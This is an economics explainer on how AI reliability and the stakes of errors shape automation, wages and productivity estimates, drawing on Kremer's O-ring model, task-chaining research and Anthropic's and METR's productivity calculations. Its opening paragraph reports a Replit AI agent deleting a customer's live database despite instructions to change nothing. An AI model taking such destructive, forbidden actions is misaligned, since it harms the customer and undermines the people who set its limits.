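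Companies have tightened their rules after failures. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a run of outages, would have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon disputed how large a part AI had played in the outages.

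The two fixes have very different effects on labour. Senior sign-off requires a scarce person to review every change, which uses up much of the time AI saved. Replit's fix adds almost no work per change, and it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Firms that limit the damage this way can hand over more work to AI without waiting for it to become more accurate.

Fewer young programmers have jobs, although people still supervise AI's work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of the decline.

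### Does safety require slow adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly through work where errors are serious, and that it should. They treat inventing a method, turning it into products, and changing how people and institutions work as separate steps. The last step is usually the slowest. Electricity took decades to raise factory output because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

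In consequential work, they add, developers can't learn how a system fails from laboratory tests alone. Developers have to use it on a small scale, watch what goes wrong, fix it and expand, and each round takes time because moving faster would put people at risk. Driverless cars are one of their examples. Another is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical records company Epic. When outside researchers tested it at a Michigan hospital system, it missed two-thirds of cases.

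Waymo's long wait and Utah's phases fit this account, but Waymo's growth since 2023 fits it less well. Careful testing took more than a decade, but a company doesn't have to repeat all of it for every new car, because the cars run the same software and what one encounters can improve the others. A hospital can't copy an experienced surgeon this way. A long delay before the threshold therefore doesn't imply a slow spread after it. Cities still differ, as the weaker result in San Francisco shows, and the freeway pause suggests that new conditions can bring setbacks.

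General-purpose AI also reaches high-stakes work without going through the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow it down. Lawyers began using ChatGPT for legal research without anyone having to approve it for that purpose. The American Medical Association found that 66% of US doctors used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Much of that use was for notes and paperwork, and few workers who prescribe treatments use AI to do it, but a doctor who already has the software open can ask it a harder question at any time. Patients also ask AI medical questions without involving a doctor.

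The sepsis tool shows why hospitals should be cautious, but also that many were not, since hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before the outside test. IIHS describes a similar problem in ordinary cars with partial automation, where the driver is supposed to stay alert. Supervising is monotonous, so drivers' attention declines, and many trust the system too much. Human checks required by law can weaken in practice long before the AI is reliable enough to work without them.

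Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these cases prove their point about safety, since the harm came from people who moved too fast. That seems right, but the record supports their claim about how quickly people should adopt AI better than their forecast of how quickly people will. Lawyers, hospitals and drivers all started relying on AI before anyone had shown that it was reliable enough, while radiologists still read every mammogram after a large trial had gone well. A forecaster who assumed that use follows measured reliability would have expected adoption too late in the first three cases and too early in the last.

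## What changes when one bad step can spoil the whole product?

Infante's publisher loses $50 for every bad sentence it prints, regardless of the quality of the other 4,999. In a lot of other work, the loss from a mistake in one step depends on how well people did the other steps. In January 1986, cold weather stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. As a result, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, and it made no difference how well its thousands of other components worked.

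Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, turned this into a model of production. A product takes several steps, and the quality of a step, q, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone has done it. A quality of 0.95 could mean that a worker does the step perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or that the worker always knocks 5% off its value. If a perfect product is worth V and takes n steps, its average value is

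V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Economists call tasks whose qualities multiply like this quality complements. Ten steps at 99% quality leave about 90% of the product's value, and ten steps at 95% leave only 60%. If nine steps are perfect and one has a quality of 80%, the product keeps 80% of its value, and extra care on the other nine can't raise that. Kremer also assumes that hiring more people can't make up for low quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

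### Where an error-prone machine is worth least

In Kremer's model, careful workers end up working with other careful workers. Suppose a perfect product is worth $1,000 and takes two steps, and there are four workers, two with a quality of 0.9 and two with 0.6. Two mixed pairs make $540 each, or $1,080 in total. If the careful workers pair up and the careless ones do too, the pairs make $810 and $360, or $1,170 in total. Pairing like with like makes at least as much for any two qualities a and b, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)², which is never negative. Competition also leads to this pairing. A firm that already has one careful worker gains $270 by replacing a careless colleague with a careful one, while a firm with one careless worker gains only $180, so the first firm can offer a higher wage.

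The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose two firms each make a product that takes ten steps and is worth $10,000 if perfect. Every worker has a quality of 0.99 at the first firm and 0.90 at the second. An AI can do any one of the steps with a quality of 0.90. The second firm will use it as soon as it costs less than the wage, because it does as well as the person it replaces. At the first firm, the AI cuts the average value of the product from $9,044 to $8,222, so it is worth using only if it costs at least $822 less per product than the worker. An error-prone machine is therefore least worth using where the product is most valuable and the other workers are most careful.

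This also explains where the L in the cut-off rule comes from. In a chain of steps, the loss from ruining one step is whatever the product would have been worth if that step had gone well, which is $9,135 at the first firm and $3,874 at the second. So the stakes of a task rise when people or machines get better at the other tasks. For example, the tenth step becomes more important once an AI does the other nine almost perfectly. The stakes fall when other tasks are done worse. In one of Kremer's examples, quality halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, and output falls by 75%, as does the reward for getting better at any of the other tasks.

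The order of the steps matters if someone can spot a ruined product and stop working on it. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if the rest was good enough. The best workers do the last steps because a late mistake destroys more finished work than an early one. If each of ten stages adds $100 of work, a ruined first stage wastes $100 and a ruined last stage wastes $1,000. By the same logic, a firm that can catch bad work between stages should use an unreliable AI for the early ones.

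### What happens to the time that AI frees up

In Kremer's model, each worker does one step. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the same multiplication to one worker who does many tasks. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task depends on the time spent on it. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

Suppose a job has ten tasks, the worker has ten hours, and the quality of a task equals the number of hours the worker spends on it. Output is the product of the ten qualities. Without machines, the worker spends an hour on each task and output is 1. A machine can do any task with a quality of 0.8, somewhat worse than the worker does in an hour. If machines do five of the tasks, the worker can spend two hours on each of the others, so output rises to 0.8⁵ × 2⁵, or about 10.5.

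| Tasks done by machines | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Output if no task's quality can exceed 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | none left | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Output is highest when five of the ten tasks are automated. Each machine after the fifth does more damage to the product than the worker's extra time can make up for. With all ten automated, output is about a tenth of what the worker produced alone, even though each machine is only 20% worse than the worker.

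The gains in the third column are unrealistically large because they assume that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. If that were true, a firm could give the worker 20 hours instead of ten, double the quality of all ten tasks and multiply output by 1,024. Firms would have done this long before AI. In most jobs, extra time eventually adds almost nothing, as with a third hour spent proofreading a letter. The last column assumes that extra time can make a task at most 20% better than one hour's work. The best plan is then to automate two tasks. Automating five makes the product worse than it was without machines, though it leaves the worker four spare hours, which the firm could use to make something else or to cut its wage bill.

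One of three conclusions Gans and Goldfarb draw from the model is that a firm can't decide which tasks to automate by evaluating each one separately. Automating one task changes how much time the worker has for the others, which changes the value of automating them.

Firms may also have to automate several tasks at once or none at all. Suppose each machine rents for 1.5 units of output. The first machine raises output by only about 1.1, so a manager who tries one machine at a time would reject them all. But five machines together cost 7.5 and raise output by 9.5. If the rental price falls slowly, the firm rents nothing until the price reaches about 1.94, and then automates four tasks at once. This result also depends on the value of extra time. With quality capped at 1.2, the second machine adds less than the first, so the firm has no reason to rent them together.

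Their third conclusion is that workers' pay can rise when machines do part of the job. In the uncapped example, a worker and five machines produce 10.5, while ten machines without a worker would produce only 0.1. Employers would compete for a worker who adds that much output.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks are complements, exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace. In the uncapped example, the worker is still busy for all ten hours at a score of 50%. The same score can understate the gain in output. If tasks were separate, automating half of them would let the worker make twice as much in the same time, but in the example the worker makes more than ten times as much. At 90%, the score overstates the gain, because separate tasks would allow ten times the output and the example gives 1.3 times. A forecaster therefore can't tell from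 the score alone which way to correct it.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In the ten-task example, this raises output substantially only if the machines are very good. Nine machines of quality 0.8 leave output barely higher than without them, but nine of quality 0.99 raise it to 9.1.

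The model also weakens the idea that low-stakes tasks add little value. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours of a ten-hour case on paperwork in which mistakes hardly matter, and splits the other six between three tasks, any of which could lose the case if done badly. If AI does the paperwork, each of those three tasks gets an extra 80 minutes. Even if that raises the quality of each by only 10%, the value of the work goes up by a third. Someone who looked only at the tasks AI had taken over would miss this gain.

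### Checking only the end of a run

In the O-ring model it doesn't matter whether the tasks AI does are next to each other, but it matters a great deal in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats a job as a sequence of steps and lets AI do several in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the last. A data scientist, for example, might decide what question to answer, have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check the report and present the findings.

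If the check shows that something went wrong, the AI does the whole chain again until it succeeds. The average time the chain takes is therefore the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step once, divided by the chance that every step in the chain goes right. Their main example has three steps, and the times could be minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
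|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, only step 3 is faster with AI, so a person should do steps 1 and 2, and the total is 35.4 minutes. Step 2 takes six minutes by hand but nearly 12 with AI, because the person has to check several failed attempts. But if AI does all three steps in a chain, the total is only 15.6 minutes. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so the person checks roughly four attempts at four minutes each. AI then does step 2, which it fails 70% of the time, because stopping for a person to do it would lose the 25 minutes saved on step 1.

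This depends on the model's assumption that the person notices every failure, so errors take up time but never reach the customer. If the check instead catches 90% of failures, about 22% of the products that pass it are wrong, compared with about 1% when a person does the first two steps without mistakes. Even 90% is far more than the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught. The chain still saves about 23 minutes per product, but it is worth using only if a wrong product takes less than about 110 minutes of work to put right. Long chains therefore suit work in which failures are either obvious or quick to put right.

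The order of a job's steps also matters. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the job takes about 24. The job's exposure score would be the same either way. In a February draft, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand AI the research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, while a tutor does these things between a student's questions.

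The last improvements in AI can also save the most time, as with Infante's translators. In a two-step version of the example, the AI's success rate on the easy step starts at 50%, and its success rate on the hard step improves along with it. Raising the easy step's rate to 92% cuts the total time from 14 to a little over 10. Raising it from 92% to 100% cuts the time to 4, because the firm can then chain the two steps.

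The evidence that firms already work this way is suggestive but not strong. Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings with Anthropic's usage data. O*NET doesn't record the order of an occupation's tasks, so they asked a language model to put them in order. Tasks that people do with AI sit next to each other more often than they would by chance. But the average run of these tasks is only 1.45 tasks long, so most runs are a single task.

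They also compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did, which is sizeable given that only 13% of all tasks involved AI. Tasks two places away made no difference once they accounted for the kind of work. The effect could still have other causes, since Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task tend to use it for others. The data also don't show whether anyone skipped a check between two steps.

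It is less clear whether firms use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. They did in business processes such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in order. Across 872 occupations, Demirer and colleagues found no clear effect, although their February draft had reported one. The order of steps is more reliable for the business processes, but the data on AI use is weaker, because the researchers had to guess AI use by matching each step to the most similar O*NET task.

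### When is work really like an O-ring?

In some work, doing one part badly makes the other parts worth less, as with a bridge, an operation or a legal brief that rests on an overruled case. But if a help desk answers 100 separate emails and five answers are bad, the other 95 are worth as much as before. Collins (2013), in *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, describes the economist Garett Jones's version of Kremer's model, which divides the economy into O-ring work and "foolproof" work that one error can't ruin. Most error-tolerant work would fall into the foolproof group.

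Some work is the opposite of an O-ring process, because one success is enough. If an AI writes 20 slogans and each has a 10% chance of being good, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. The AI's high failure rate doesn't matter as long as the company has someone who can recognise a good slogan.

Even in O-ring work, multiplying the success rates of each step can make AI look much less reliable than it is. By this method, an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, but the result depends on what counts as a step. Kremer notes that a waiter's job can be treated as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a quality of about 0.99 each, so splitting a job into more tasks doesn't create more errors.

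The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, but its errors all fall on the same difficult cases, it completes 95% of products rather than 60%. The real figure is usually somewhere in between. METR's GPT-5 agent always completed some tasks near its time horizon and always failed others, which suggests that an AI's errors cluster a good deal.

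When work is checked between steps, a mistake wastes some time but doesn't ruin the whole product. Suppose a product takes ten one-hour steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If nobody checks until the end and a failed product has to be started again, each good product takes 16.7 hours on average. If someone notices each mistake immediately and only that step is redone, it takes 10.5. One false step ruins a mathematical proof, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable language.

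AI makes frequent checking less attractive if people still have to do the checking. Suppose AI does the ten steps almost instantly and each check takes 15 minutes. Checking every step takes about two hours and 40 minutes per good product, while checking only the end takes 25 minutes. Checking replaces redoing work as the main use of time, so firms have a reason to let errors build up in the middle and hope to catch them at the end.

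Spares can help as well. If an AI does a step well 90% of the time, two independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one is good. Making two attempts at each step raises the chance that ten such steps all go right from 35% to 90%, provided somebody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. But a spare doesn't help when the same cause spoils both it and the original. Each joint in Challenger's boosters had a second O-ring as a backup, and the cold stiffened both. Asking the same AI twice, or asking one model to review the work of another trained on similar data, runs the same risk.

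The O-ring model is probably most accurate for one worker or one team. Weak links matter less across the whole economy because, for example, a customer who gets a bad meal can go to another restaurant. The economists on the podcast empiricrafting concluded that substitution and reorganisation matter much more at that level. However, Jones and Tonetti use a model of the whole economy in which the scarcest task still limits output.

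### What happens to wages

The O-ring model explains why the remaining tasks could become more valuable, but not who will be able to do them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect on wages depends on whether machines take over the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Workers must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If machines take over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the job, so wages rise. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall.

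Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over after 1980. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as working out prices and kept counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
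| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official lists of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and measured how expert a task was indirectly, by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

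Low-stakes tasks can still require expertise, such as writing the first draft of a well-tested program. If AI writes the draft and the tests are good enough, programming could follow the same path as inventory work, with more people in the job and lower pay. But as long as someone has to find the errors that the tests miss, the job still needs an expert. In the long-run version of the chaining model, a firm's worker needs only the skill to check the last step. How well AI's work can be checked may therefore determine whether programming follows inventory work or remains an expert job.

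Autor and Thompson (2026) make the same case about AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*, but early evidence only partly fits their theory. *AI Exposure Scores (2026)*, a research review, describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. In that study, only automation that lowered the expertise a job needed predicted stagnant wages and job losses. The wage result agrees with Autor and Thompson, but they found the opposite for jobs. One possible reason is that employers can stop hiring within months, while less expert workers may take years to move into a job that has become easier to enter.

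The effect on jobs also depends on demand. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and demand stays the same, the firm needs only one worker. It keeps all ten only if it can sell 100 a day.

According to the newsletter, firms also have much more to gain from automating a job's last remaining task than from automating one task out of 20, because only the last one lets them stop paying the salary. Long-haul truck drivers could therefore be at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. Driving is most of a trucker's job, while a consultant also has to win over clients and coordinate a team. One reader of the post concluded that office workers may become increasingly valuable until firms suddenly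 don't need them.

Firms can also change which tasks a job includes instead of cutting the job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a senior job can survive automation while the junior job that used to supply it with work disappears. This might partly explain the fall in employment among young software developers, who often started out by writing code for a senior colleague to review.

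## How does a share of automated tasks become a gain in output?

The O-ring model deals with one product or one worker. To estimate AI's effect on a whole economy, forecasters have to add up savings on thousands of tasks, and many forecasters start from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, when a task becomes slightly cheaper, output rises by the task's share of all costs times the percentage fall in its cost. If typing up invoices accounts for 2% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same workers and machines.

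If the savings are small, a forecaster doesn't need to know how tasks combine to produce output. A firm that keeps its costs down has already shifted its spending until an extra dollar adds about as much output on one task as on any other. A dollar saved on invoices therefore raises output about as much as a dollar saved on surgery.

Stakes don't appear in this rule. Suppose a nurse spends two hours of a 12-hour shift on paperwork and one minute checking the dose of an injection. If AI halves the paperwork time, it saves 8.3% of the labor cost of the shift. If it halves the checking time, it saves 0.07%. The check matters far more to the patient, but the faster paperwork adds 120 times as much to output.

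A low-stakes task can contribute a lot to output if it takes up many well-paid hours. When Anthropic first estimated Claude's effect on US productivity, in November 2025, software developers accounted for 19% of the total gain, about three times as much as any other occupation. Good tests make much of developers' work error-tolerant, but there are many developers and their time is expensive. This weakens the idea that low-stakes tasks have little value, at least when value means output.

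### Does pay reflect stakes?

Most of the costs in these calculations are wages, so stakes could still affect the results if employers paid more for work where mistakes do more harm. To some extent they do, as in Kremer's model, where careful workers earn more. But pay also depends on how many people can do a job and how much customers want it. Anthropic's June report puts the hourly wage at $80 for marketing managers and $68 for pharmacists, although a pharmacist's mistake is more likely to kill someone. The usual method also gives every hour within a job the same wage, however much harm a mistake could do.

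Forecasters could account for stakes by counting the harm from errors as a cost, but they usually don't. Suppose the nurse's check goes wrong once in 10,000 times, and each wrong dose does $1 million of harm. The average harm per check is then $100, while the wages for it are 75 cents. An AI that halved the error rate would prevent an average of $50 of harm per check, slightly more than the $45 it saves on two hours of paperwork. Most of that benefit would go to patients as better health, which barely counts toward GDP. Estimates based on wages therefore miss most of the value AI could have in dangerous work once it makes fewer errors than people, and most of the harm it could do there before then.

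### From a headline share to hours saved

Suppose someone reports that AI has automated 40% of tasks. Three more numbers turn this into a saving:

| Step | Share of all working hours |
|---|---|
| The automated 40% of tasks fill 30% of hours | 30% |
| AI succeeds at 70% of this work | 21% |
| Each success saves 60% of the time, after checking | 12.6% |

The headline figure of 40% therefore becomes a 12.6% saving in hours. Since wages make up roughly 60% of US costs, total costs fall by about 7.6%. Stakes mostly affect the time saved on each task, because people check dangerous work more thoroughly. If checking cut that saving from 60% to 10%, these tasks would save only 2.1% of all hours.

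The calculation assumes that failed attempts take no time. If a person instead spends 40% of the normal time prompting the AI and checking its work, finds that the result is useless and then does the task by hand, the failures use up 3.6% of hours and the saving drops to 9%. With these numbers, AI wastes time overall if it succeeds on fewer than 40% of attempts.

Published conversions differ mainly in which of these steps they include. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, taken from Eloundou and colleagues, by labour's share of costs (0.57) and by the share of time that AI saved in an experiment. It reports that workers with AI in that experiment were 1.81 times as productive as those without, and that each further year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. At that rate, the time saved would rise from about 45% to about 64%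 after five years. The calculation uses the full exposure share, so it assumes that people will use AI for every task it could speed up.

The model behind Anthropic's scenario tool also accounts for how widely people use AI. In one case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030. People use it 40% of the times they do those tasks, and each use cuts the cost by about 36%. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, then rises by only about 3%.

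### Can people use the time they save?

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small savings. If a task becomes ten times as fast, the result depends on whether people can use more of what it produces. Economists usually model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) aggregator, a formula that combines the amounts of all tasks into one level of output:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

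Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, ωᵢ is its initial share of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people do about 0.5% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below one, tasks are complements, and the slow tasks become bottlenecks. When σ is above one, people shift their time towards the tasks AI has sped up.

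Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the gain for a worker who can move hours freely between tasks. If s is the share of time that the faster tasks took before AI, and b is how many times faster they have become, output is multiplied by

((1 − s) + s × b^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ equals one, this becomes b^s. Suppose AI speeds up half of a job tenfold:

| Elasticity | Output if hours can move | Output if hours stay where they are |
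|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.82 times | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2.31 times | 1.82 times |
| 1 | 3.16 times | 3.16 times |
| 1.5 | 4.33 times | 3.92 times |
| 2 | 5.50 times | 4.33 times |

A job in which each report needs an hour of writing and an hour of interviews illustrates the first row. If writing takes six minutes instead, each report takes 1.1 hours rather than two, so the worker finishes 1.82 times as many in the same time. Even instant writing could only double output, because the interviews would still take an hour. If the worker couldn't spend the spare time on more interviews, there would be no extra reports.

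Nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity of substitution between a worker's tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates run from below one to above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily firms substitute capital for labour. That may be a poor guide to how easily a teacher can substitute lesson planning for time in class.

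Workers seem able to move at least some of their hours from automated tasks to other work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used résumés and job adverts to study how US firms applied AI between 2010 and 2023. Employers asked less often for skills related to the tasks AI had taken on. Jobs shrank as a share of a firm's employment when AI had a larger average effect on their tasks. But among jobs with the same average effect, those where the effect was concentrated in a few tasks grew. Hampole and colleagues attribute this growth to workers shifting their effort to their other tasks. Their data mostly predate chatbots, which affect a wider range of work.

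The gain in output depends as much on when the time share was measured as on the elasticity. Suppose AI makes a task that fills 10% of someone's time five times as fast. If the 10% was measured before AI, Cunningham's formula gives a gain of 8.7% with fixed proportions and 40% with an elasticity of two. If it was measured after the worker adopted AI, as shares from usage records are, the gain is 40% with fixed proportions and 8.7% with an elasticity of two. In the last case, the task must have taken only about 2% of the worker's time before AI, so speeding it up adds little to output.

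### Anthropic's estimate, adjusted

Anthropic's productivity estimate shows how much these choices matter. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and how long they took with it. The average saving was about 80%. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of the job's time, which Claude also estimated, and by the job's share of US wages. METR (2026) summarises the calculation as follows. Claude covers about 11% of tasks by wages, and a saving of 80% makes them five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, gives about 18%. If the whole economy adopts AI over ten years, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which was already about 1.8% a year. Using the logarithm assumes an elasticity of one.

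In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million chat conversations and a million records of business traffic. Both again gave 1.8, because business customers use Claude for fewer kinds of task but save more time on each. The researchers then changed their assumptions:

| Assumption | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Base estimate | 1.8 |
| Weighted by Claude's success rate | 1.2 (chat), 1.0 (business) |
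| Elasticity of 0.5 within each job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Success rate and elasticity of 0.5 together | 0.8 (chat), 0.6 (business) |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Rarely observed tasks included | about 5 |

Even one extra percentage point a year for a decade would be a large effect, because it would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Accounting for failures cuts the base estimate by a third or more, but the cut is far smaller once the estimate allows for bottlenecks. When slow tasks limit output, making the others five times as fast adds little more than making them three times as fast. Applying both reductions in full would give about 0.6 for chat, instead of the 0.8 that Anthropic calculated. Anthropic's calculation counts a failure only as lost time, but reliability would matter much more in O-ring work, where a failed step can spoil the rest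 of the product.

The bottleneck adjustment may lower the estimate too much. Anthropic's formula averages the speedups, weighting each task by its original share of the worker's time, so it appears to hold the hours for each task fixed. In the example of the job where half the work is sped up tenfold, an elasticity of 0.5 with fixed hours gives 1.82 times the output, the same as fixed proportions give when the worker can move hours between tasks. Cunningham's formula suggests that letting hours move would raise the estimate for an elasticity of 0.5 from 0.7–0.9 to roughly 1.2. The estimate for an elasticity of 1.5 would also rise, but by less.

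The reliability adjustment may be too small. Anthropic's researchers multiply each task's gain by its success rate, which averaged 67% for chat. They justify this by assuming that each task consists of smaller ones and that people use Claude only for those it does well. This requires people to know in advance where Claude will fail, and agents' own confidence has been a poor guide to that. If people instead try Claude on everything and redo the failures by hand, the average task takes 53% of its original time, with 20% for the attempt and 33% for redoing failures. With that figure, METR's calculation gives about 0.7 points a year rather than 1.2.

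Including rare tasks changes the estimate more than any discount does. The base estimate of 1.8 points includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Lowering the cut-off to 15 raises it to about 5 points. Anthropic's researchers chose 200 because it reproduces the estimate from their first sample, which had a similar threshold. The method assumes that everyone in the country who does a task above the cut-off will get the speedup. Fifteen conversations in a million are weak evidence for that, but a cut-off of 200 counts no gain from many real uses of AI.

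### How much of this is Claude's own opinion?

Claude supplied the times with and without AI, the share of the job that each task takes up and the success rates. Anthropic tested the time estimates on 1,000 software tasks whose actual times developers had recorded. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts (1 would mean a perfect ranking). That is respectable given that Claude saw only each task's title and description. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and the test didn't cover the estimates of time with AI.

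Those estimates probably overstate how much time AI saves, because they leave out time spent after the conversation, such as checking figures or rewriting paragraphs. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, though one found that work took longer with AI. In METR's calculation, a saving of 40% would give about 0.6 points a year, and a saving of 14% would give less than 0.2. Some of those trials tested older models, so current models may save more time.

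The success rates are a bigger problem for the question of stakes. Claude judges whether a task succeeded by reading the transcript, but the most dangerous errors are those nobody has noticed by the end of the conversation. It would probably count a legal memo that omits the controlling precedent as a success. The 67% success rate therefore excludes failures that wasted only a few minutes of the user's time, but may include errors that later prove expensive.

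The results also reflect an earlier stage of AI use. The January estimate uses data from November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long-running agent tasks, which chat transcripts do not fully capture.

### Work that people do because AI made it cheap

METR thinks the 1.8 figure is probably too high for another reason, which applies to nearly every estimate based on usage records. Each entry on O*NET's list covers a group of tasks. For example, one entry for translators includes legal documents, scientific works and news reports. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person, but Anthropic's method applies that speedup to all the hours translators spend on the entry.

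Suppose a translator uses Claude only for texts where a rough version is good enough, and these take up 30% of the translator's time. The 80% saving then cuts the translator's total time by 24%, but the method records a cut of 80%. If people choose which documents to give Claude by how much harm a mistake could do, this is the most direct way that automating low-stakes work first would inflate an estimate of output. The list of tasks wouldn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't distinguish translating contracts from translating menus.

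People also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR's example is an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI then cuts a code change to one hour. There are three ways to measure the engineer's gain:

- **The old day's work.** Four documents and four-fifths of a code change would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of 67%.
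- **The new day's work.** The engineer now finishes four documents and four code changes, which would once have taken 24 hours, a gain of 200%.
- **The value of the work.** If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, the gain is 124%.

METR shows that, for someone who divides their time sensibly, the gain in value always lies between the other two. Asking how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand gives the largest of the three.

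The time AI saves on a task can be far greater than the value it adds. Cunningham, who works at METR, imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would otherwise take eight hours. This looks like two days' work in one, but nobody was doing a daily eight-hour review before. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for things people do only because AI has made them easy. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt. This saved a huge amount of time, but if the apps had been worth much, somebody would probably have built them earlier.

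Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers say they feel two to ten times as productive while national statistics show little change. Many of these tasks are probably low-stakes, but the gain is smaller because the work wasn't worth its old cost. A cheap first look at a medical scan that nobody would otherwise have read could be a Cadillac task with high stakes.

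### How much of a working day can AI do?

Counting tasks can also understate how much of a job AI covers, as Anthropic's measure of effective coverage shows for some jobs. Data entry clerks have nine tasks and Claude covers two of them, so ordinary coverage is 22%. Suppose that one of the two takes up 24 hours of a 40-hour week and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, while the other takes up two hours and Claude succeeds at it 50% of the time. Weighting the two tasks by hours and success then gives an effective coverage of about 50%.

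Microbiologists score lower on effective coverage than on the share of tasks covered. Claude covers half of their tasks, but not the hands-on research with laboratory equipment that takes most of their time. If the covered half filled ten hours of a 40-hour week and Claude succeeded 70% of the time, effective coverage would be under 18%. Occupations where Claude covers nearly every task also generally score lower on effective coverage, because Claude fails at some of those tasks or misses the longest ones.

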